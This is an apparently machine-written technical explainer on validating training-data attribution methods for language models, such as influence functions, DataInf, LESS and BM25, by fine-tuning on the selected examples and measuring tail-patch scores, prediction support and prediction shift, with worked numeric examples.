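# Validating data-attribution scores by fine-tuning on the selected examples

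## What attribution scores claim and why they need testing

Training data attribution means tracing a machine-learning model's output back to the training examples that led to it. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) defines an attribution method as a function that gives each training example a real-valued score for its importance to one output of a trained model. Researchers use these scores to explain predictions, to find mislabelled or poisoned data and to decide what a model should train on.

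Attribution scores are estimates, and most methods compute them without testing what happens when examples are added or removed. One check that needs little compute is to train the finished model slightly more on the highest-scoring examples and see whether this raises the probability of the output in question more than the same training on random examples does. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Compact Example-Based Explanations for Language Models*, run this check on three small language models. Here, the test instance is the prompt and output under study, the original prediction is the output itself, and the selection is the handful of high-scoring examples.

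### Losses, gradients and fine-tuning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The log-likelihood of an output is the sum of the logarithms of its tokens' probabilities. Suppose an output has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their product is 0.1, so the log-likelihood is about −2.30. If training raises the last probability to 0.5, the log-likelihood rises to about −1.61. Training reduces a quantity called the loss, which for language models is usually the negative log-likelihood (here about 2.30 before training and 1.61 after), often averaged over the tokens.

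A model's parameters are the adjustable numbers inside it. The gradient of the loss on an example is a list with one entry per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. A training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, and the learning rate sets how far. Fine-tuning continues this procedure on a model already pretrained on general text, usually with a smaller and more specific dataset.

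LoRA (low-rank adaptation) is a form of fine-tuning that takes less compute than training all the weights. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, freeze each original weight matrix W₀, add to it the product BA of two thin matrices, and train only B and A. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 8, this leaves 65,536 trainable numbers instead of about 16.8 million. Attribution also takes less compute, because the gradients need only cover B and A. Schoenegger and Roth restrict their gradient-based scores to the LoRA layers for this reason. Such scores cover the fine-tuning data but not the effect of pretraining on the frozen weights.

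### Gradient dot product and cosine

The simplest gradient-based score follows from one line of calculus, which Xia, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *LESS*, restate from earlier work. Write g for the gradient of the loss on the test instance and gᵢ for the gradient on training example i. A plain training step on example i moves the parameters by −ηgᵢ, where η is the learning rate. To a first approximation, the loss on the test instance then changes by

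−η (g · gᵢ)

The dot product g · gᵢ multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds up the results. If the sum is positive, the step lowers the loss on the test instance, so the original prediction becomes more likely. Researchers call training examples that have this effect proponents. *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data* (Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues, 2022) uses the term for the examples that taught a model a fact. TracIn, a method from 2020, adds up such dot products over several checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training.

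A long gradient can have a large dot product with the test gradient even when the two point in mostly different directions. Cosine similarity divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients, so it depends only on the angle between them. Suppose a toy model with two parameters has a test gradient of (3, 1), and that the gradients are (2, 1) for example A and (20, −30) for example B. The dot product ranks B above A (30 to 7), but cosine similarity ranks A above B (0.99 to 0.26).

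### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought a tool from robust statistics to the same problem. Give example i a tiny amount of extra weight in the training objective, let the parameters settle at their new optimum, and measure how fast the loss on the test instance changes as the weight grows. The answer has a closed form:

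influence of example i = −gᵀ H⁻¹ gᵢ

Here gᵀ is the test gradient written as a row, so the product is a single number, and gᵢ is the training example's gradient. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The Hessian has one row and one column for every parameter and describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Multiplying the influence by −1/n, where n is the number of training examples, gives an estimate of how the test loss would change if example i were absent.

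Koh and Liang interpret the inverse Hessian as the "resistance" of the other training points. Moving the parameters in a direction where the loss curves sharply would raise the loss on many other examples, so the inverse Hessian gives that direction less weight. It gives more weight to directions that the other data hardly constrain. If the curvature in the toy model is 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second, the product gᵀH⁻¹gᵢ is 1.6 for A and −24 for B. B has the largest dot product, but including the inverse Hessian changes it from a proponent into an example that works against the output.

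Papers use different sign conventions for influence scores. Koh and Liang's formula has a leading minus sign, so a helpful example has a negative influence, because extra weight on it lowers the test loss. *RelatIF* (Barshan, Brunet and Dziugaite, 2020) drops the minus sign, so helpful examples have positive scores. In *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), a positive score likewise means that removing the example would lower the model's confidence. Sorting from the wrong end selects the examples that most oppose the prediction, and sorting by absolute value mixes supporting and opposing examples.

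The derivation assumes a strictly convex loss, one shaped like a bowl, and parameters at its minimum. Neural networks do not meet these assumptions. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), a study of how language models generalise grammar, notes that for neural networks influence functions approximate a different quantity, the proximal Bregman response function, which is roughly the effect of reweighting an example while keeping the model close to its present predictions. H is also too large to invert directly, since it has 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters.

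### DataInf, LESS and BM25

*DataInf* (Kwon, Wu and colleagues, 2023) makes the inverse Hessian manageable, starting from two standard simplifications. First, when the loss is a negative log-likelihood, the average of the matrices gᵢgᵢᵀ over the training examples can replace the Hessian, which removes the second derivatives. Second, the calculation treats each layer separately. It also adds a small constant to the diagonal, because the matrix may otherwise have no inverse.

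DataInf's own step is to invert each matrix and then average the inverses, instead of averaging the matrices and then inverting the average. Each inverse has a simple formula, so DataInf never has to store a large matrix. Each layer then contributes the ordinary gradient dot product minus a correction for directions that the example shares with the rest of the training data. Changing the order introduces an error. For example, the inverse of the average of 2 and 4 is 0.333, while the average of their inverses is 0.375. Kwon and colleagues' bound on the error grows with the square of the number of parameters in a layer, so they recommend the method for LoRA, which trains few parameters per layer.

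LESS was instead built to choose fine-tuning data for a particular skill. Xia and colleagues first fine-tune a model with LoRA on a small random part of the data and save a checkpoint after each of four epochs (passes through that part). They compute gradients at each checkpoint and compress each gradient to 8,192 numbers by random projection, which roughly preserves dot products. For the candidate training example, they use the update that Adam, the usual optimiser for language models, would make. Adam rescales gradients using running averages of past ones, so its steps differ from the plain gradient step above. The score is the cosine between the test gradient and this update, weighted by the learning rate and summed over the checkpoints.

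BM25 is an information-retrieval method that Akyürek and colleagues use as a baseline. It treats the test instance and each training example as bags of words and scores them by the tokens they share, giving rare tokens more weight. The calculation uses no gradients and doesn't involve the model, so two models that gave the same answer to the same prompt would get identical BM25 rankings, even if one of them had never trained on the top-ranked documents.

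### Why a ranking can look right and be wrong

Park and colleagues call judging a ranking by reading its top examples subjective and often unreliable. They point out that two images can look alike without one having had much effect on how the model treats the other. Text has the same problem. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) explicitly distinguishes causal influence, which attribution aims to measure, from overlapping wording. Akyürek and colleagues give the example of a model that already knew a fact before fine-tuning. A fine-tuning sentence that states the fact taught the model little or nothing, even if it looks like a convincing source.

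Gradient-based rankings can also mislead, because an example with a large gradient can rank first for very different queries. In the toy model, example B had the larger dot product with (3, 1), and it would also have the larger one with a test gradient of (1, −1), by 50 to 1. Barshan and colleagues found this pattern in an image classifier. When they listed the five most positively influential training examples for each of 10,000 test images, only 4,869 distinct examples filled the 50,000 places. Many such examples are outliers or mislabelled, because examples the model predicts badly tend to have large gradients. Xia and colleagues observe that short completions also have larger gradients, since averaging over many tokens shrinks the result, so an uncorrected score favours short examples.

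Normalising the gradients is the usual remedy. In Barshan and colleagues' experiment, scoring each example relative to its overall effect on the model raised the number of distinct examples to 26,430. But an outlier's large effect may be real. Barshan and colleagues acknowledge that someone debugging a model may want to see outliers, and object to them only as explanations of one particular output. Dividing by the gradient's length builds a preference against outliers into the score. Whether the resulting list has more effect on the prediction still has to be measured.

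Repetition is a separate problem that normalising does not fix. *DIVINE* (Bhatt, Chien and colleagues, 2021) shows that the top-ranked examples are often so similar that reading five of them adds little to reading the first. The methods miss this because they rate each example on its own and treat the importance of a group as the sum of its members' scores. If five near-copies of a sentence taught the model a phrase, all five may score highly, even though the model would still have learned the phrase with any one of them removed. Schoenegger and Roth treat both the recurring outliers and the repetition as reasons to distrust selecting the top k examples by score. They focus on small k, from 1 to 25, because a person cannot read thousands of documents as an explanation.

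### Two questions a test can ask

Asking how much a training example mattered to a model can mean at least two things. *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods* (Wei, Padhi and colleagues, 2024) separates them into contribution and sensitivity. Contribution is how the model would differ if it had never seen the examples, and the direct way to measure it is to retrain from the original starting point without them. Sensitivity is how the finished model reacts to the examples now. Wei and colleagues propose further training, starting from the finished model, as the standard for measuring it.

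How much an example contributed to a model's past training can differ in either direction from how much one more step on it would change the model. An example may have contributed a lot, even as the model's only source for some fact, but have a gradient close to zero now because the model learned it thoroughly (saturation). Another step on it would then do almost nothing. A document that was never in the training set contributed nothing, but a step on it may change the prediction considerably. LESS depends on this because its purpose is to find useful data for future training. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) concludes that the examples that most influenced a model in the past need not be the best ones to train it on next.

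Published work does not always separate the questions, and a single project may use both kinds of score. *Small edits, large models* (2026), which studies how Wikipedia edits affect language models' values, ranks documents with TrackStar, which measures how closely a document's gradient aligns with a query's. It also uses MAGIC, which works backwards through a recorded fine-tuning run to estimate how the loss on the query would change if a document were left out. MAGIC scores depend on the order of the documents during fine-tuning, so the study repeats the calculation with five random orderings for each set of queries.

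Contribution is hard to test because it requires so much retraining. Koh and Liang already called retraining for every removed point "prohibitively slow" in 2017, with far smaller models. Schoenegger and Roth score 86,600 training examples for 1,000 test instances, so leaving out each example in turn would take 86,600 training runs. Removing only the examples selected for each test instance would still take up to 1,000 runs for every attribution method and every value of k. Training is also partly random, so each run would need repeating to distinguish a small effect from noise. According to Park and colleagues, methods that learn their scores from models retrained on random subsets of the data may need tens or even hundreds of thousands of models. *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for attribution in language models, describes this repeated training as a burden on evaluation too. Many people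 who want to explain a model cannot retrain it at all, because they downloaded the finished weights and have neither the training code nor the checkpoints.

A step of further training on ten examples needs only the trained model and those examples. It produces a change in log-likelihood, while the units of an attribution score depend on its formula, so researchers usually compare the two by rank. Spearman correlation, written ρ, measures how closely the ranks of the values in two lists agree. It is 1 when both lists put the items in the same order, −1 when one order is the reverse of the other, and near 0 when ranks in one list don't tend to rise or fall with ranks in the other.

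## The basic test: train on the selection, then measure support and shift

For a single test instance, the test runs as follows:

1. Give the finished model the prompt x. Record its output y (the original prediction) and the probability it assigns to y. To measure changes in the alternatives as well, record the whole distribution over possible next tokens.
2. Rank the candidate training examples by attribution score and take k of them, usually the top k. These are the selection S.
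3. Copy the model, take one training step on S, and calculate the probability of the recorded output y again. The updated copy does not write a new answer.
4. Go back to the finished model, draw k training examples at random (R), and take one step on them with the same settings.
5. Compare the copies.

Every step starts from the finished model, so nothing carries over from the selection to the random examples or from one test instance to the next. Published versions of the test differ mainly in how they make the final comparison. In the formulas below, p(y|x) is the probability the finished model gives y after the prompt x. This probability becomes pₛ(y|x) after a step on the selection, pᵣ(y|x) after a step on the random examples, and pᵢ(y|x) after a step on the single example i.

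### Tail-patch scores

The test's earlier form comes from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. They wanted to evaluate attribution over a whole pretraining corpus, where removing examples and retraining is not feasible. Their largest model has 8 billion parameters and trained for two passes on C4, a corpus of web text with 160 billion tokens. Starting from the final checkpoint and keeping the pretraining settings, they take a single step on a single retrieved example, which they call a tail-patch step. They do this separately for each of the ten highest-ranked examples and average the changes:

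tail-patch score = (1/k) Σᵢ [pᵢ(y|x) − p(y|x)]

The sum runs over the k examples, and y is a target text that the researchers choose, such as "USA" after the prompt "Carleton College is located in the following country:". Chang and colleagues average the score over all their queries and report it as a percentage. The score is a difference between two probabilities, so +0.90% means a rise of 0.90 percentage points, for example from 40% to 40.9%. The formula doesn't include a random baseline, so comparing against one requires calculating a second score for random examples.

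Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, replace the separate steps with one. They put the 128 highest-ranked examples into a single batch and train on it once:

batched tail-patch score = pₛ(y|x) − p(y|x)

Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, also use a batched step, and report tail-patch scores for a model with 70 billion parameters.

A third version, from *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* by Berdoz and colleagues, also trains on the top k examples in one step. It ignores the direction of the change and divides by the original likelihood:

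absolute tail-patch score = |p(y|x) − pₛ(y|x)| / p(y|x)

A score of 7% means that the output's probability rose or fell by 7% of its starting value.

### Prediction support and prediction shift

Schoenegger and Roth put the random baseline inside the measure. Prediction support is the difference between two log-likelihoods:

prediction support = log pₛ(y|x) − log pᵣ(y|x)

Support is positive if the original prediction is more likely after a step on the selection than after a step on random examples. The finished model's probability cancels when one change is subtracted from the other, so an output can have positive support even if it became less likely than it was at the start. For example, if an output's probability starts at 0.70 and falls to 0.68 after the selection and to 0.66 after the random examples, its support is +0.03 in log-probability. *STRIDE* (Dagli, Harrasse and colleagues,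 2026) computes a score called Lift in the same way, from the log-probability change due to the attributed examples and the change due to random ones.

Support only follows the output that the model gave. Prediction shift covers the alternatives too. It uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. To calculate it for distributions P and Q, average them into a third distribution M, then add up how far each of them lies from M:

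JSD(P, Q) = ½ Σ P log(P/M) + ½ Σ Q log(Q/M)

The sums run over all possible outcomes. The divergence is 0 when P and Q are identical, and with natural logarithms it reaches its maximum of about 0.69 when they have no outcome in common. Swapping P and Q makes no difference. If P is the finished model's distribution, Pₛ the distribution after a step on the selection and Pᵣ the distribution after a step on the random examples, then

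prediction shift = JSD(P, Pₛ) / JSD(P, Pᵣ)

A value of 1 means that the selection moved the predictions as far as the random examples did. For a one-word answer, the distribution covers the model's vocabulary. For a longer output, there are too many possible texts to list, so an implementation has to compare next-token distributions at each position in y and then add or average the results. The published formula doesn't specify which, so anyone repeating the experiment should report their choice.

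### Schoenegger and Roth's experiment

Schoenegger and Roth designed the two measures to check selection relevance, a score they calculate from gradients without any training. They look only at whether the score and the training test agree, and treat neither as ground truth.

The three models, each from a different family, are OLMo 2 and Llama 3.2, with 1 billion parameters each, and Qwen 2.5, with 0.5 billion. Each model trained for one pass over all of Tülu 3, an open dataset of prompts and responses for teaching models to follow instructions. Fine-tuning used LoRA with a rank of 16, an effective batch size of 32, a maximum length of 1,024 tokens, and a learning rate that fell linearly from 0.0001.

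The 86,600 candidate examples are a random 10% of this dataset, and the 1,000 test instances are a separate sample. The other 90% also shaped the models but cannot be selected. If a single training example was the main source of an output, it had only about a one in ten chance of being among the candidates.

Schoenegger and Roth ranked the candidates with DataInf, LESS and BM25, then built selections of 1, 5, 10 and 25 examples from the rankings. For DataInf and LESS, the simplest strategies took the examples with the lowest, highest, largest absolute or smallest absolute scores. In their sign convention, the most negative scores mark the most helpful examples. Other strategies aimed for variety. One took the top 100 examples of a ranking and picked a subset that represents those 100 well, with a setting λ that balances this coverage against the attribution score, so that only coverage counts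 at λ = 1. They also included DIVINE and AIDE, two existing methods for choosing diverse examples.

Each test takes one training step on a single batch containing the whole selection, at a learning rate of 0.00001, and compares the result with one step on a random subset of the same size. Applying one strategy to every combination of test instance, model, attribution method and k takes 36,000 such steps, not counting those on random subsets. Schoenegger and Roth say they used models of this size because of the computation required.

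### A worked example with three words

Suppose a model has only three possible answers to a prompt: Canberra, Sydney and Melbourne. It gives them probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, so its original prediction is "Canberra". The table shows the effect of a training step on random examples and of a step on each of two selections, A and B.

| | Finished model | After random step | After selection A | After selection B |
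|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Sydney | 0.20 | 0.195 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| Melbourne | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Batched tail-patch score | | +0.01 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Absolute tail-patch score | | 1.4% | 7.1% | 7.1% |
| Prediction support | | 0 | +0.055 | −0.088 |
| Divergence from finished model | | 0.000066 | 0.00160 | 0.00149 |
| Prediction shift | | 1 | 24 | 23 |

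Selection A supports the prediction, with a support score of log 0.75 − log 0.71, or about +0.055. Selection B works against it, with a score of log 0.65 − log 0.71, or about −0.088. Both selections moved the probability of "Canberra" by five points, but B's score is larger in magnitude, mainly because the random step raised that probability by a point. Compared with the random step, A's result is four points higher and B's is six points lower.

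The two selections have almost the same prediction shift, at 24 and 23. Both moved the distribution much further than the random step did. The divergence has no sign, so a high shift without a support figure could come from a selection that explains the output or from one that contradicts it. The absolute tail-patch score cannot distinguish A from B at all.

The ratios also make the changes look larger than they are. For small changes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence grows roughly with the square of the distance moved. Selection A moved "Canberra" five times as far as the random step did, which squares to 25, close to the ratio of 24. The denominator is only 0.000066, so a small change in it has a large effect on the ratio. If the random step had moved the three words only half as far, to 0.705, 0.1975 and 0.0975, A's shift would be about 98 instead of 24, while its support would rise only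 from 0.055 to 0.062. In an average over many test instances, a few cases where the random examples had almost no effect could outweigh all the others. Schoenegger and Roth analyse the results by rank correlation, which limits this effect because an extreme value counts only as the highest rank. A median would also be safer than a mean.

Shift picks up changes that support misses. A step that ended at 0.71, 0.24 and 0.05 would have a support of exactly zero, because "Canberra" is as likely as after the random step. Its shift would be about 79, because the model now gives Sydney a much higher probability than Melbourne. Whether that matters depends on what the selection is supposed to explain, and it probably doesn't matter for explaining why the model answered "Canberra".

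### Signed or absolute change

Presenting training examples as support for an output implies that they make that output more likely, and only a signed measure can show this to be false. Schoenegger and Roth study explanations of this kind. They point out that a selection with high influence scores could support a different answer, as selection B does.

Berdoz and colleagues argue for using the absolute change for open-ended text. A generated paragraph can mix facts, style and composition from many places, so they do not expect all influence on it to have the same sign, and they treat the test as a sensitivity analysis. The measure also suits their attribution method, which ranks examples by the absolute size of a change in loss. Its top examples may shift the output in either direction, and a signed test would count shifts in one direction against the method even though its scores do not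 indicate direction.

When the changes are averaged without their signs, random increases and decreases no longer cancel, so noise alone produces a positive score. For a small model that Berdoz and colleagues trained on Project Gutenberg books, training on random examples changed the likelihood of generated passages by about 43% to 54% on average, depending on k. A score of 60% would therefore mean little for that model, but a good deal for their Wikipedia model, where random examples scored below 9%.

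Batching can also hide the effects of individual examples, because the absolute value is taken after those effects are combined. If one example in a batch would raise the output's probability by five points and another would lower it by five, the combined step may leave the probability unchanged, and the absolute score is then close to zero even though both examples matter. Measuring sensitivity to each example would require taking a separate step on each one and averaging the absolute changes.

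The signed measure seems the better default, because the sign can be dropped later but can't be recovered from an absolute score.

### Probability or log-probability

Changes in probability are easy to read and work well for short answers, but they depend heavily on the output's starting probability. A rise from 0.50 to 0.60 is ten percentage points, while a rise from 0.001 to 0.002 is only a tenth of a point. In log-probability, the second rise is larger (0.69 versus 0.18) because the output became twice as likely. Probability may be the better choice for judging whether the model would actually give an answer, while log-probability is more useful for measuring how strongly a step pushed towards an unlikely answer.

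For long texts, log-probability is almost the only workable measure. Li and colleagues test their GPT-2 model on passages of 512 tokens. Even if the model gave every token a probability of one half, the passage would have a probability of about 10⁻¹⁵⁴, and no training step would change that by a visible number of percentage points. They describe the score as an increase in the passage's probability in the main text, but as an increase in log-probability in the appendix. Only the appendix's description is plausible, because the reported scores are around 4 to 8.

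The absolute tail-patch score deals with very small probabilities in another way, by dividing by the original likelihood. For small changes, this gives nearly the same number as the change in log-likelihood. For large changes it is lopsided, because a likelihood can fall by at most 100% but can rise without limit. Berdoz and colleagues report an average score of 133.8% over 25 generated texts for their method's single top example on Wikipedia text, so at least one of those texts must have more than doubled in likelihood. If one text became ten times as likely, it alone would add 36 percentage points to the average score, but only 0.09 to the average change in log-likelihood.

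Log-likelihood is summed over tokens, which makes support hard to compare across outputs of different lengths. A support of +2 is a large effect for a one-word answer, but for a 200-token response it is only 0.01 per token. When lengths vary widely, an average mostly reflects the long outputs unless each value is divided by the number of tokens.

### One example at a time or a batch

Training on each example in a separate step shows which one had the effect, but it takes more steps. The evaluation by Chang and colleagues covers 5,415 facts, so ten steps per fact come to 54,150 steps per attribution method, compared with 5,415 if the examples for each fact were batched. A batch fits better when the selection as a whole is the explanation, as it is for Schoenegger and Roth.

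The two forms are closer than they look. In a batch, training normally uses the average of the examples' gradients, so the change in the test instance's loss, which is about −η (g · gᵢ) for a small plain step on one example, becomes approximately

−η (g · g₁ + … + g · gₖ) / k

This equals the average of the k changes that separate steps would produce. The results differ when the steps are large enough for the gradients to change along the way, or when the optimiser rescales the gradient before applying it, as Adam does. They also differ if the code sums the examples' losses instead of averaging them, because the step then grows with k.

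Under this approximation, a batched step does not penalise repetition, because five copies of a sentence have the same average gradient as one copy. Filling the selection with copies of the strongest example would therefore be a good way to maximise support. The test can show that a selection pushes the model towards the output, but not that its members contribute different things.

Averaging also makes scores depend on k. For TrackStar, the attribution method of Chang and colleagues, the tail-patch score is +1.90% for the top example alone, +1.40% for the top three, +1.18% for the top five and +0.90% for the top ten. The examples ranked two to ten therefore average about +0.79% (calculated from the first and last figures), less than half the effect of the top one. Methods need to be compared at the same k.

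### The model's own output or the correct answer

Schoenegger and Roth measure the likelihood of text that the model generated, as do Berdoz and colleagues. Chang and colleagues measure the likelihood of the correct answer, whether or not the model gave it. Li and colleagues use passages from Wikipedia articles that they kept out of training.

When the goal is to explain an output, the obvious target is the model's own text, including its mistakes. Berdoz and colleagues' Wikipedia model, prompted with "Mount Everest.", gave the height as 8,948 metres, about 100 metres too high. A test that used the right height as its target would favour training examples that correct the mistake over examples that might account for it. Similarly, when Chang and colleagues asked their model for the language of the word "Présent", it answered "English". One of the passages that TrackStar found for this answer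 is a web page repeating many times that an entry is only available in English. A search for passages supporting the correct answer, "French", would probably have missed it.

Using the correct answer as the target has practical advantages, though. It stays the same across models, so Chang and colleagues can compare models of 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters on the same targets. For facts, there are also known sentences that state the answer, and attribution methods can be evaluated against them.

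The choice of target also affects the size of the scores. Chang and colleagues split their results by whether the model answered correctly, and the tail-patch score was +0.69% for facts it got right and +1.42% for facts it got wrong. Both figures are for the 8-billion-parameter model with the full version of TrackStar, averaged over the top ten examples per fact. The target was the correct answer in both groups, so for the facts the model got wrong, the test did not measure support for the model's own answer. The model was wrong on 1,592 of the 5,415 facts, and weighting the two scores accordingly gives +0.90%, which is consistent with the overall result.

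TrackStar selected the examples in this experiment from 19.6 million sentences in Wikipedia abstracts. The model was trained on C4, so it may not have seen these sentences before, and the scores measure what the model would learn from them now. In a separate experiment, Chang and colleagues retrieved passages from C4, where the average was +2.11%. The split into right and wrong answers applies only to the Wikipedia experiment.

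BM25 ignores the model entirely, but its score also doubles on facts the model gets wrong, from +0.30% to +0.66%. The score for sentences that the dataset itself lists as stating the fact rises from +0.32% to +1.10%. TrackStar's higher score on these facts therefore doesn't show that it finds better examples for them. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to room for improvement, since a training step cannot add much when the model already gives the correct answer a high probability.

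The sampling of facts may have widened the gap. The sample includes at most 100 facts that all three models got wrong from each of six frequency groups, or 600 in total, so at least 992 of the 1,592 wrong answers are about facts that one of the smaller models got right. Many of these were probably near misses, which are easier to improve than answers about facts the model never learned. The sample is also much easier than the full set of 1.2 million facts. The 8-billion-parameter model got 71% of the sample right, compared with 32.4% of the full set.

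Using the model's own output as the target does not remove this effect. A model often gives its own answer a high probability, especially when the answer is short. If that probability is 0.98, no training step can raise the log-likelihood by more than about 0.02, but a bad step can lower it by any amount.

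## How much to train, and what the training measures

The amount of training affects what the test measures. A very small step measures the slope of the test instance's loss at the finished model, which gradient-based attribution methods already calculate. With a larger step, the result also depends on the curvature of the loss. After many steps, the result describes a model that may no longer behave like the one under study.

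### From one step to a dot product

The approximation −η(g · gᵢ) from the first section comes from treating the test loss L as a straight line near the finished model's parameters θ. If the parameters change by a small amount Δ, the loss changes by roughly the slope along each parameter times the distance moved along it, added up over all parameters: L(θ + Δ) ≈ L(θ) + g · Δ. A plain step on the selection sets Δ = −ηgₛ, where gₛ is the average gradient of the selected examples. The log-likelihood is minus the loss, so it changes with the opposite sign:

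log pₛ(y|x) − log p(y|x) ≈ η (g · gₛ)

The same holds for a step on random examples, whose average gradient is gᵣ. Subtracting one from the other gives

prediction support ≈ η g · (gₛ − gᵣ)

Garima, Liu and colleagues (2020) built TracIn on this approximation in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*. In its ideal form, TracIn adds up the drop in test loss at every training step that used a given example. A fine-tuning test measures only the term that one more such step would add at the end of training, not the whole sum.

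The approximation can be very accurate. Garima and colleagues trained a network with 240,000 parameters to recognise handwritten digits, and compared the predicted and actual change in loss at each update for 100 test images. The Pearson correlation, which measures how closely points follow a straight line, was 0.978. The survey *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) objects that TracIn's derivation assumes plain gradient steps on one example at a time, which is unrealistic for modern training runs. The objection has less force for a fine-tuning test, because the experimenter can choose a batch size and optimiser that satisfy the assumption.

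The approximation's error grows with the square of the distance moved, so it fails first for examples with large gradients. The toy model from the first section shows this. Its test gradient is (3, 1), and examples A and B have gradients of (2, 1) and (20, −30). Suppose the test loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 1 along the second. The table compares the predicted and actual changes in loss.

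| Learning rate | A, predicted | A, actual | B, predicted | B, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | −0.007 | −0.007 | −0.030 | −0.028 |
| 0.01 | −0.070 | −0.068 | −0.300 | −0.055 |
| 0.02 | −0.140 | −0.132 | −0.600 | +0.380 |

At the lowest learning rate, example B supports the prediction four times as strongly as example A. At 0.01, A supports it more strongly than B, and at 0.02 a step on B makes the prediction less likely. B's gradient is 16 times as long as A's, so at the same learning rate a step on B moves the parameters 16 times as far. Two people could therefore test the same ranking at different learning rates and reach opposite conclusions about B.

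### Is the test circular?

If a method ranks examples by the plain dot product of gradients at the finished model, taking a small step of plain gradient descent on those examples repeats the calculation behind the ranking. If the top-ranked examples then raise the likelihood of the original prediction more than random ones do, this confirms that the code works and the step was small enough, but it is weak evidence that the examples explain the output.

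BM25 uses no gradients, so its top examples may have no effect on the model. A positive result for BM25 is therefore more informative. DataInf is much closer to the dot product than its derivation suggests. Wei and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between the two sets of scores was typically above 0.95, because DataInf's correction for the rest of the training data was small. LESS shares less of the calculation with the test, since it adds up cosines over several checkpoints.

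A gradient-based ranking and a one-step test can also fail in the same way, because both depend on gradients at or near the finished model. If the true source of an output now has a gradient close to zero, both will miss it, and their results will agree.

However, a good reply to the circularity objection is that no large-scale method ranks examples by the exact dot product. LESS compresses its gradients, and Schoenegger and Roth apply the same compression to DataInf. Training uses the full gradients, so it can reveal what the compression lost. Chang and colleagues found that tail-patch scores rose with the number of dimensions they kept. For their largest model, the scores were still rising at 65,536 dimensions, but the researchers stopped there because the stored gradients for C4 already took up 87 terabytes.

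Small implementation errors can also ruin a ranking. TRAK multiplies its scores by a factor that depends on how confidently the model predicts the training text. When Chang and colleagues applied this factor once per example instead of once per token, the method almost stopped finding sentences that state the fact in question. Its mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when a correct sentence always comes first, fell from 0.122 to 0.001. A training step could catch a mistake like this with little compute.

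The reply is weaker for influence functions, because a small plain step is not a neutral test of them. In the toy model, the influence function gives B a score of −24, meaning that B works against the output, but a small plain step on B raises the output's likelihood. Both calculations are correct. The influence function estimates the effect once the parameters settle at a new optimum, while the step measures the slope before they settle. A test with small plain steps will therefore favour dot products over influence functions even if the influence functions are accurate.

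The test also trains on the selected examples as a group. A small, plain gradient step only averages their individual effects, so training on them together adds little unless the step is larger or the optimiser rescales it.

### Why the optimiser matters

So far the step has been proportional to the gradient, so an example with a gradient ten times as long moves the parameters ten times as far. Suppose instead that the optimiser rescales every step to the same length c. The parameters then move by −c gᵢ/|gᵢ|, where |gᵢ| is the length of the example's gradient, and the log-likelihood changes by about

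c (g · gᵢ) / |gᵢ| = c |g| cos(g, gᵢ)

The length of the test gradient, |g|, is the same for every candidate example, so ranking the candidates by cosine similarity predicts the order of their effects, while ranking them by dot product may not.

Adam comes close to this case when it starts with no stored gradient history. It keeps two running averages for each parameter, m for past gradients and v for their squares, and moves the parameter by −ηm/√v. On the first step, after the standard correction for starting at zero, m equals the gradient and v equals its square, so each parameter moves up or down by η regardless of the size of its gradient. In the toy model, this first Adam step changes the test loss by about −4η for A and −2η for B, compared with −7η and −30η for plain gradient steps. Cosine similarity correctly ranks A above B for the Adam step, while the dot product ranks B above A.

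Adam behaves differently if it keeps the averages from the original training run. With the usual settings, a new gradient gets a weight of a tenth in m, but its square gets a weight of only a thousandth in v. The divisor √v therefore hardly changes, and the effect is again proportional to the size of the gradient, unless the gradient's entries reach roughly 30 times their usual size. The best simple predictor in this case is a dot product that first divides each entry of gᵢ by √v.

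Gradient clipping has a similar effect to a fixed step length. It shortens any gradient above a set length to that length, so with plain gradient steps, all examples whose gradients exceed the limit move the parameters equally far.

*Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats the usual argument for cosine similarity, that it keeps outliers from dominating. A second reason is that some optimisers rescale their updates. This may partly explain why normalising gradients improved tail-patch scores for Chang and colleagues, who trained with one such optimiser, Adafactor. They found the improvement surprising in theory and attributed it to reduced noise.

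Rescaling the step to a fixed length also makes it a test of the examples as a group. For example, if the test gradient is (1, 0) and two examples have gradients of (1, 5) and (1, −5), each example has a cosine of only 0.20 with the test gradient. In a batch, their second entries cancel and the average is (1, 0), so the whole step goes in the useful direction. The pair therefore has about five times the effect of either example alone, which a method that adds up individual scores would not predict.

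### What Wei and colleagues measured

The most systematic evidence on how much to train comes from Wei and colleagues. They designed their measure of sensitivity for people who have only the final model, with no checkpoints and no way to rerun the original training. It works as follows:

1. Start from the final model, train it further on the whole training set, and record the loss on the test instance.
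2. Start from the same final model, train it further on everything except example i, and record the loss again.
3. Subtract the first loss from the second. A positive result means that the loss is higher without the example, so the example helps.
4. Repeat with the training data in different random orders and average the results.

The subtraction is necessary because most neural networks have not fully converged when training stops. More training changes their predictions regardless of the example used, and without the subtraction this change would look like an effect of the example.

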